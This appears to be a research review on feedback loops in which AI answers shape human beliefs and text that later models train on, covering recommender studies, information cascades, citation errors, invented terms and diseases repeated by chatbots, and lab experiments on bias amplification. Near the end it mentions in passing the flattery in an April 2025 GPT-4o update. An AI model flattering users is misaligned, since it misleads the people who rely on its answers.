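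The fading after a single training may be partly due to the simulation's design. The system could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, and users could choose each item only once, so its best recommendations eventually ran out. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the data to account for the system's influence, much as Ensign and colleagues did for patrols. In early tests, this made users better off and less alike.

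More accurate predictions don't necessarily stop recommenders from narrowing users' interests. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study in which a perfectly accurate recommender narrowed them quickly, while random choices and a growing pool of items slowed the narrowing. They also cite a study of a music service in which people who saw recommendations bought more music, and their purchases became more alike.

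### What people would have watched anyway

A recommender's influence is hard to measure because people often click on things they would have found without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat but might have searched for one next anyway. Recommenders account for roughly 10% to 30% of activity and revenue on shopping sites by simple click counts, but those counts include some clicks that would have happened without them.

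Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two influences. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they chose 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule.

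On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the real person. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content and small for those who watched mostly centrist content. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

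This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pushing these viewers further to the extremes in early 2023. It doesn't apply to the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce harmful recommendations. The method also treats everything a person watched as their own preference, even though earlier recommendations may have helped form it.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that directly measured the opinions of 8,883 people who watched political videos on a copy of YouTube. In the first three experiments, some people received balanced recommendations and others received slanted ones, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposing side. The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos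 liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12.

Opinions on gun control and the minimum wage hardly moved. The largest statistically reliable effect of the slanted recommendations was 5 points out of 100, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment tested the popular "rabbit hole" theory by showing some people increasingly extreme videos, and Liu and colleagues again found only minimal shifts in opinion. But people watched for only about 23 minutes on average, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul also quotes researchers who warn that even slight amplification can do damage across so many users.

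### Switching a feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect over a longer period. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, compared with staying on the same feed.

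| Outcome | Chronological users who switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users who switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities matching those of Republicans | up 4.7 points | up 0.9 points |
| Think the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | up 5.5 points | down 1.0 point |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | up 7.4 points | down 0.8 points |
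| Follow a conservative account | up 3.7 points | up 0.2 points |

None of the changes in the right-hand column was statistically significant. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found that switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no effect on political attitudes. That seemed to suggest that the algorithm had little influence, but Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. X's algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after switching it off, so the chronological feed still shows those activists' posts.

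If this is right, part of what Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted as users' own preferences could have come from past recommendations. However, the people in the X experiment who started with the chronological feed had turned down the default setting, so they differed from the other group and may have reacted differently to the algorithm for other reasons. The effects were also limited to particular issues, and neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

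Gauthier and colleagues report that a later experiment on X changed the hostility of people's feeds by moving posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps explain the mixed results, since changing a feed's hostility seems to matter more than changing its political balance. The expert adds that the study measured short-term effects at the height of the 2024 US election campaign.

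### From feeds to shared answers

Personalised feeds can lead different users in different directions, so many of their effects cancel out across a population. A chatbot is more likely to give everyone the same wrong answer to a question, and those errors don't cancel out. The difference is one of degree, because chatbots adapt some answers to the user, and X's algorithm moved opinion in one direction on average even though its feeds are personalised.

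A feed influences people mainly by choosing what they see, whereas a chatbot can argue with them. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100, while the slanted recommendations that Liu and colleagues tested moved them by at most 5. The studies differed in topic and method, so the comparison is rough, but the weak effects of recommendations are little reason to expect weak effects from AI advice.

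Forgetting old data helped YouTube's sidebar adjust quickly because the automated accounts chose moderate videos regardless of what the sidebar recommended. In the policing model, forgetting old data made the error grow faster because new records came only from places where the program had sent patrols. For AI advice, giving more weight to recent pages should therefore help when people test claims for themselves and do harm when they mostly repeat chatbot answers.

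The policing correction is hard to apply to web pages. A police department knows where it sent its patrols, but an AI developer usually can't tell which trip reports began with a chatbot's answer. Users' ratings of a chatbot's answers may be easier to correct. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what they recommended alongside what users chose. A developer that stores past chats could likewise check whether its model had already told a user that the spring was safe, and give less weight to that user's later approval of the claim.

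Weighting the data cannot make up for tests that people have stopped doing. Someone would have to test a few springs that the chatbot already labels safe, just as the department has to send some patrols to Southside.

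## How copied claims come to look like evidence

Copied claims can mislead readers because a reader can see how many people repeat a claim, but usually not how many of them checked it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even people who reason correctly can all end up following the first two people in a queue, including when those two are wrong.

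### Two choices that decide for everyone

Suppose hikers arrive one at a time at two springs, an upper and a lower one. Only one is clean, and without any clues, each is equally likely to be the clean one. Each hiker has a clue, such as a local's remark, that points to the clean spring 75% of the time. Hikers can see which spring earlier hikers chose, but they don't know each other's clues.

1. The first hiker's clue favours the upper spring, so she drinks there. Anyone watching can work out what her clue was.
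2. The second hiker's clue also favours the upper spring, and he drinks there too. If it had favoured the lower one, the two clues would have cancelled out and he would have tossed a coin.
3. The third hiker's clue favours the lower spring. But the two earlier choices put the odds at 4.2 to 1 in favour of the upper one, and her clue only cuts them to 1.4 to 1. She drinks at the upper spring.
4. The fourth hiker knows that the third would have gone to the upper spring whatever her clue, so her choice tells him nothing. He starts from the same 4.2 to 1, ignores his own clue, and so does everyone after him.

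The second choice adds less to the odds than the first because the second hiker might have been tossing a coin.

This is an information cascade, a series of choices in which people have good reason to ignore their own information. With clues of this quality, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give a 19% chance that the queue settles on the contaminated spring. A hiker alone would choose it 25% of the time, so a thousand hikers do only slightly better than one. If they had shared their clues, they would almost certainly have found the clean spring.

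Cascades also break easily. However long the queue gets, the odds favouring the upper spring never exceed 4.2 to 1. Suppose a ranger posts a notice favouring the lower spring by 2 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one hiker's clue. The odds fall to 2.1 to 1, and the next hiker whose clue favours the lower spring has reason to go there. In the paper's calculations, an average of ten public reports per thousand people, each as reliable as a private clue, raises the chance of ending up with the right choice from 81% to 98%.

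A possible real case is a village in New Mexico where farmers could choose a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Between 1945 and 1947, the share of growers who planted it rose from zero to 60%. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

The hikers in the model know how little they can learn from the queue, but real people often don't. A hiker who double counted, treating ten earlier choices as ten independent clues, would put the odds at about 59,000 to 1, and the ranger's notice would make no difference. Double counting brings a cascade much closer to lock-in.

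A more accurate first hiker can leave later hikers worse off. If the first hiker's clue is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second hiker should ignore his own clue and follow the first, and the whole queue then depends on one clue. If the first hiker's clue is slightly less reliable, the second hiker uses his own, and everyone from the third hiker on is better off. A chatbot that all the hikers consult first, and that is slightly more reliable than any one of them, would be in the first hiker's position.

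### Papers that cite papers

Unlike the hikers, scientists can look up the evidence behind an earlier claim. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) examined how well this works for one claim in medicine. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, muscle produces beta amyloid, a protein also found in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscle. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations that dealt with this claim.

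Authors tended not to cite papers whose results weakened or contradicted the claim. A newcomer who followed the references back from a recent article would therefore mostly find papers that supported it. Many of the papers that repeated the claim had no data about it, so the literature grew much faster than the evidence. Some authors also stated the claim as fact while citing a paper that had proposed it as a hypothesis, which made it seem more certain without a new experiment.

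*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies, an article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations, while studies by its supporters cited one another heavily. The review isn't neutral, since it is sceptical of the operation and calls those supporters "believers". Authors may also have had other reasons for not citing the article.

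Sometimes a chain of citations leads to no evidence. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced one claim about food through a network of 764 documents and another about water through 2,926. It counted the citation chains that ended at a document that either stated the claim without a source or didn't contain it. An unsupported statistic may still be correct, but its citations aren't evidence for it.

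### The Brazilian aardvark

Wikipedia asks its editors to cite published sources, which normally keeps invented facts out. Circular sourcing defeats this rule when a writer repeats an unsourced Wikipedia claim in a publication and an editor then cites that publication as the claim's source.

In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. By May 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in the New Yorker article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*, the name had appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a university press book. Wikipedia still had the name, now with a 2010 Telegraph article as its source.

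The mistake came to light because Breves talked about it. Checking the footnote wouldn't have exposed it, since the footnote led to a real article in a national newspaper. Wikipedia's page history documents the edit, and the later uses are in print. We can only infer that the newspapers got the name from Wikipedia, directly or through another site, but the inference is strong because a web search found no use of the name before the edit.

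A nickname is an odd sort of mistake, because it becomes true if enough people use it. Spring water doesn't become safe that way.

### A microscope that doesn't exist

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, though it sounds like a laboratory technique. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two unrelated errors and then looked for it in language models.

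- The first error happened when someone digitised two papers from the 1950s. The process ran together words from neighbouring columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.
- The second was probably a mistranslation. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.
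- When Snoswell and colleagues gave GPT-3 extracts from the original papers to complete, it consistently produced the phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't, but the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Reviewers and editors at several journals had let it through. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that covers withdrawn research, reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper that Springer Nature later retracted. When someone questioned another paper, Elsevier at first defended the wording. Its editor took the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

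The errors in the scans and the early papers are documented, as is the phrase's appearance in model output. How the phrase reached the models is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about different models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came through the web archive Common Crawl.

The influence step has the weakest evidence. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and the fraud investigator Alexander Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked it up from the old scan and that other papers then plagiarised the model's text. But AI can't explain the first Iranian papers, which came out before GPT-3. Later authors could have made the same translation error or copied an earlier paper. Another publisher, MDPI, corrected an article by changing "vegetative" to "scanning", which fits a translation error. Nobody has shown that any author took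 the phrase from a model, which must have happened at least once for the loop to be complete.

In the test of the models, a model that completed an extract from a paper with that paper's own odd phrase may have memorised the passage. It might still write "scanning electron microscopy" if a researcher asked for help with a methods section. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems, but finding it in a few models up to early 2025 doesn't show that it is permanent.

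Such a phrase is hard to remove, because a developer who deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Investigators could trace this error only because the wording is so strange.

### An eye disease that nobody has

To create a false claim that she could follow, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it in early 2024.

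The preprints weren't meant to fool a careful reader. Their lead author's name translates as "lying loser", at least one said outright that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Smithsonian magazine took these answers from a report in Nature. Some of the answers were to questions that already named the disease, and a chatbot can describe a disease even if the name appears in none of its sources. Others were to questions that only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. These are better evidence that the chatbots drew on the team's texts, because a chatbot that gave the invented name without being prompted with it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from those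 texts.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots suggested the invented disease only after more common explanations such as allergies and conjunctivitis. She attributes the result mainly to training on Common Crawl, though she also mentions that chatbots take in live information. The dates suggest that at least some of the answers relied on live search. The answers appeared no more than about four months after the first texts about the disease, which would have been little time to crawl the texts, train a model on them and release it.

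A medical journal then published the disease as fact. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra) reported on 250 patients in India with dark circles under their eyes. Patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day looking at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. Soon after discussing screen time, the paper described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light and cited a source for it. The real association with screens would have made the invented disease seem plausible.

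The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision.

The invention, the chatbots' answers and the journal article are all documented, but a link between the answers and the article is not. The doctors might have heard of bixonimania from a chatbot, but they could equally have found a preprint through an ordinary search. Osmanovic Thunström also says that the article made models treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible and would complete the feedback loop, but the interview includes no comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the article.

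### Which papers models choose

Models could also distort the literature while citing only real papers, if they keep choosing the same ones. Journals can't correct this with a retraction, as they can a paper about an invented disease. Well-known work tends to attract further credit because it is already well known, which sociologists call the Matthew effect.

Models asked for references seem to reproduce this effect. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT favoured older, highly cited articles from renowned journals. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, who also found a strong preference for highly cited papers and prestigious journals, but found that models favoured more recent work.

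A famous paper may also be better, or may appear so often in the training text that the model has memorized it. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) lists other signals that might influence a model, such as the authors' citation records, the journal's prestige and the university's name.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed those signals. They kept the titles and abstracts of 120 real papers on one machine learning topic, but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, a model saw 30 papers chosen at random and could cite at most ten.

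If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most cited papers would have received 15.6% of all citations. They received 23.3% to 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model also left 2 to 20 papers uncited, although each paper came up about 30 times. In trial runs without the ten-paper limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. A chatbot's short reading list is more like the runs with the limit.

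The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as those from the same company. Even the best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration.

Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the pieces, except that they chose papers without writing reviews. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly what random choice would give for that smaller set. But one person made 41 of the 53 selections, so this is mostly a comparison with a single expert. The models' preferences remained when they, too, only had to choose papers.

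The experiment doesn't show that models prefer already famous papers. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, so the set excluded obscure papers and the field's classics. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models have absorbed scientists' citation habits or share an idea of what a citable paper sounds like.

They also repeated the task for 12 rounds with eight of the models, each time adding the models' own papers to the pool. By the end, the original papers made up 8% of the pool and received about 16% of the citations. Repetition didn't change the strength of the models' underlying preference, but citations never made a paper more likely to appear in a later round. A real search engine that ranks papers partly by citations would show cited papers more often, so an early preference could grow as the hikers' queue did.

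## Whether the complete loop has been observed

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) treats the loop as already closed. On its account, biased answers influence people's decisions, those decisions go back into training, and each new model is more biased than the last. Part of the evidence comes from hiring experiments in which people largely adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI system. Those experiments cover the first step, but they don't show that a later model learned from the decisions or became more biased as a result.

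Nobody seems to have observed the complete loop. To do so, researchers would have to trace an error from a model to its users, then from the users' text or ratings into a later model, and show that the later model makes the error more often than the first one did. The cases of the invented eye disease and the meaningless microscope phrase each lacked at least one of these steps, and the studies that come closest also lack one.

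### Sad faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built most of the loop in a laboratory. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new sets of faces. Then 50 new people judged each set of faces, saw the program's answer, and could change their own. In a parallel chain, people took the program's place. They saw the first group's answers, judged new sets, and passed their answers to another new group. The table shows how often each stage chose "more sad".

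| Stage | Chain with an AI | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The program or people who learned from it | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, before seeing any advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, while seeing advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The figures in the last row come from the answers people gave before they saw the advice on each set of faces, so the new group had learned the bias and wasn't simply copying. With the AI, the figure rose from 51% in the first sixth of the session to 61% in the last sixth. In the chain of people, it didn't change reliably.

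The first group chose "more sad" about 3 percentage points too often. One pass through the AI roughly doubled that error on average, and nearly quadrupled it by the end of the session. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the loop gain. But Glickman and Sharot never trained a second program on the new group's answers, and the people whose answers trained the first program hadn't seen any AI advice. A second pass might have doubled the error again or added very little. They also leave open how long the bias lasts once people stop seeing the AI's answers.

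### Why the program exaggerated

The program exaggerated the bias because the task was hard and the first group got only 63% of the answers right. If people call an ambiguous set of faces sad 53 times out of 100, a program that always gives the more common answer will call every such set sad. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the program on other answers. The program's bias was 3 points when the answers were correct except for a 3-point bias, but it called every set sad when the answers were random with the same bias.

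A loop of this kind should therefore amplify errors most on questions that people answer unreliably, because the program benefits little from following their bias on questions they mostly get right.

The first group's bias also shrank with practice. People chose "more sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter of the task and 52% after that, so the first quarter accounted for more than half of the total bias. The AI learned from all the answers together, including these early mistakes. The new group had also lost a small early bias before the AI's answers brought it back.

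People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and in 11% of disagreements with a person. When Glickman and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, the rate was 32%, so most of this difference came from the label. The gradual learning of bias depended on both the label and the answers themselves. The AI's answers still made people more biased when they believed a person had given them, but by a smaller amount.

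### An accurate AI, and a biased one

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with a program that was always accurate, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased program that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by 2 points. In longer follow-up sessions that each used only one program, the accurate program reduced the error by 3.6 points and the biased program raised estimates by about 5 points.

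The two programs had equally large effects relative to the usual variation in people's answers, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Someone who doesn't notice an influence can't correct for it or report it to a developer who asks where a judgement came from.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) found that text can also push people in either direction. In four experiments with 782 people, stereotyped character descriptions written by GPT-3.5 strengthened gender stereotypes in people's first impressions, while descriptions that went against the stereotype effectively reversed their initial bias. These experiments again cover only the influence step. Glickman and Sharot successfully repeated parts of their own work, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication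 of the full chain from people to AI to new people.

### Repeated rounds

Some researchers have run many rounds of the loop without people, by training models on earlier models' output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that this mostly didn't strengthen the models' traits. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) When each round trained a fresh model to imitate the last one, the trait usually weakened. A trait could grow when models learned from preferences and each round continued from the previous model, but not when every round restarted from the original model.

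*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) found, by contrast, that bias grew even though each round mixed 3,600 unbiased real examples with the biased synthetic ones. From round to round, the model's predicted salaries rose for men and fell for women. The experiment shows that adding unbiased real data doesn't always stop bias from growing. It doesn't show how often such growth would start by itself, because the researchers biased the synthetic examples on purpose.

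Groups that mix people and AI agents have given more encouraging results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two such experiments. Shiiku and colleagues found that groups of AI agents lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while mixed groups kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. Gaubert and colleagues found preliminary evidence that opinions were less polarised in mixed networks. This result is harder to interpret, because a group that has locked in on one opinion isn't polarised either.

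### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues, whose formal model and simulation predict lock-in, also looked for the loop in real use. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over a year. Lock-in is hard to see in chat logs, so they measured diversity loss instead.

A language model listed the concepts, such as "climate change", in each conversation. Qiu and colleagues arranged 5.4 million of these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

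To measure diversity, they take pairs of concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest branch that contains both. For each pair, r is the size of the whole tree divided by the size of that branch. Diversity is then

1 − log(average r) / log(size of the tree)

In a tree of a million concepts, two concepts with nothing in common meet only at the trunk, so r is 1. If all pairs are like this, diversity is 1. If every pair meets on a branch of 1,000 concepts, r is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

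The formula makes the measure very sensitive to repetition. Suppose one concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions and the rest have nothing in common. Only 1% of pairs are identical, but they raise the average r to about 10,000, and diversity drops to 0.33. An election that many users ask about could therefore lower the score sharply even if their other interests stayed just as varied.

### Three switches to a newer version

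Qiu and colleagues first asked whether diversity fell over time. On moral, political and religious concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When they included all concepts, it fell in both.

They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. They fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly. Gradual changes, such as people getting used to chatbots, shouldn't produce a sudden bend. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches they could test, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. The result for the later GPT-3.5 switch was less convincing on other measures. Only two of six versions of the analysis found a statistically significant fall there, and one pointed towards a rise.

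A further test followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the falls in diversity didn't come from different people joining the site. It controlled for time, language and several other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.030. The main measure, which covered 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. A strict correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, which none of the measures reached. That correction is harsh for such closely related measures, and their agreement is of some interest.

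Qiu and colleagues mention the drops after new versions in their summary for general readers, but not the rise in GPT-3.5 conversations. The paper is more careful and calls the evidence "early-stage".

### Other reasons for a bend

A new version of a model can change what people ask about without having learned anything from them. If it refuses more political questions, users will stop asking some of them. If it writes better code, they may bring it more programming problems and take their other questions to a different chatbot. Users could also move tasks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, and a news event could coincide with a change of version.

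Even if a new version did narrow users' interests, that would be evidence only for the influence step. Evidence for the return step would have to show that the version narrowed them because of what it had learned from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues assume that each update included newer human data and that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. They had no version trained without the newer data for comparison.

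The measure also covers the topics people discuss rather than what they believe about them. Someone who discusses only abortion with a chatbot for a month has a narrow range of concepts but may change their mind every day. People could also share a false belief about a mountain spring while asking about hundreds of other things.

The models in WildChat date from 2023 and early 2024. With newer conversations, researchers could use the same method to test more than three updates, and the results would be more persuasive if the bends appeared only at updates that included recent user data.

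### Narrower topics in science

The record is longer for science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

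To compare the range of topics in papers that did and didn't use AI, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers at random from each group, found the centre of each sample and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

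Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that many scientists are working on the same popular results without building on one another's work. The most likely cause they found is the availability of data. AI methods need large data sets, so scientists who use them work in areas where such data already exist.

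This is evidence that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics, not that science as a whole has narrowed. The study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and a few hundred thousand papers concentrated on fewer topics don't make the other 41 million less varied. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write the AI papers. Hao and colleagues think this is happening, but they say they can't fully establish what AI use causes.

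The study provides even less evidence of lock-in, because it measured which questions scientists work on, not whether they hold false answers to them or ignore contrary evidence. Crowding onto the same questions could even help scientists correct errors, since Hao and colleagues note that overlapping work may make results easier to replicate.

The study also doesn't include a loop between advice and belief. Most of the AI in these papers is older machine learning, such as programs that sort images or find patterns in measurements. Those programs learn from laboratory data and don't repeat scientists' opinions back to them. The results for the years since ChatGPT are in the same direction but preliminary.

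### A test that could settle it

A decisive test would use harmless mistakes, because volunteers could be hurt if they were told, for example, that contaminated water is safe. Researchers could collect several hundred obscure facts that a chatbot often gets wrong, such as the year a footbridge opened, and then proceed in four steps.

1. They assign volunteers at random to the usual chatbot or to a version with most of these mistakes corrected.
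2. The volunteers write local guides and rate answers. A log records which answers each person saw beforehand and whether they checked them anywhere else.
3. Starting from the same earlier model, the researchers train one new model with the first group's text and ratings, one with the second group's, and one with neither. All other training data stay the same.
4. New volunteers use the new models, and the process repeats for several rounds.

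The gain would be the gap in error rates between the models trained on the two groups' text, divided by the gap between the chatbots the groups used. Suppose the usual chatbot makes the mistakes in 60% of its answers and the corrected one in 20%, a gap of 40 points. If the models trained on the two groups' text make them in 50% and 20%, the gap has shrunk to 30 points, so the gain is 0.75 and the mistakes are dying out. If the gap had grown to 50 points, the gain would be 1.25. Researchers would need several training runs for each group, because two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance.

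The log matters because a gain of 0.75 could have different causes, and each would need a different remedy. People might disbelieve the chatbot, believe it but write nothing, or write pages that the developer's filters then remove.

A growing gap wouldn't be enough to demonstrate lock-in. After a few rounds, the researchers would have to give every group the same good evidence, such as a photograph of the plaque on the bridge, and count how many more rounds the mistake lasted. If it disappeared as quickly after ten rounds as after one, the loop would have spread the mistake without making it harder to correct.

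Researchers can already run parts of the loop in experiments. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) passed stories along chains of people and AI agents, using software that can coordinate hundreds of participants. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes chains in which people learn a strategy from someone in the previous generation. Some chains begin with an AI and others with only people, so researchers can check whether the AI's strategy survives among people who learned it only from other people. Neither design retrains a model on what the participants produce.

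Retraining is the hard part. Researchers could afford to retrain a small model, but the volunteers' text would make up a far larger share of its training data than any group's text does in reality, so the measured gain would be too high. They could mix in ordinary web pages and vary the volunteers' share to see how the gain changes. They would also have to try both restarting from the original model and continuing from the latest one, since the experiments without people suggest that this choice alone can determine whether a trait grows.

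Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run randomised studies, because they have the users and the long-term records. They suggest outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people. An extension can randomise what people see but can't change what the company trains on. The company could do that by leaving a random half of users' ratings out of one training run. A training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have shown how much they contributed to the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

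## How long a locked-in mistake could last

A trial with a few rounds of retraining could show whether a mistake resists new evidence, but not whether it would last for centuries. Some philosophers care more about whether a mistake would last that long than about how many people it misleads today. They are longtermists, meaning they think the right thing to do now depends mainly on how our actions could affect the far future.

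### Fifty years out of 500 million

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that Earth could support complex life for about 500 million more years. If humanity lasted that long, a mistake that misled everyone for 50 years would take up one ten-millionth of its future. A mistake about values or strategy could matter far longer if people based irreversible choices on it. In a newsletter article on AI and human reasoning, the research organisation Forethought lists decisions that people may face during very rapid AI progress, such as whether to give AI systems rights and how to divide up resources in space.

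Tarsney sets out four conditions for a change made today to do great good in the far future. For the correction of a mistake, the conditions are that the correct belief leads to much better results, someone can bring about the correction, the correction lasts, and the mistake would otherwise have lasted. The fourth is easy to overlook, but if somebody would have corrected the mistake in 2060 anyway, the benefit of correcting it now lasts only until 2060.

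### Thirty-five years or 6,900

The table shows the half-life of a mistake, assuming it has the same chance of being corrected every year. The half-life is the time after which there is a 50% chance that the mistake has been corrected.

| Chance of correction each year | Half-life | Chance it survives 100 years | Chance it survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 years | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
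| 0.5% | about 140 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

Medicine gives a rough idea of how quickly real mistakes are corrected. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, followed up the main conclusions of 474 articles on liver disease published between 1945 and 1999. In 2009, six observers judged 60% of the conclusions still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. If every conclusion had been wrong from the start and 64 years old, finding 21% of them false by 2009 would imply a correction rate of about 0.4% a year. Most were newer and many were right, so the average correction rate for the mistakes must have been higher.

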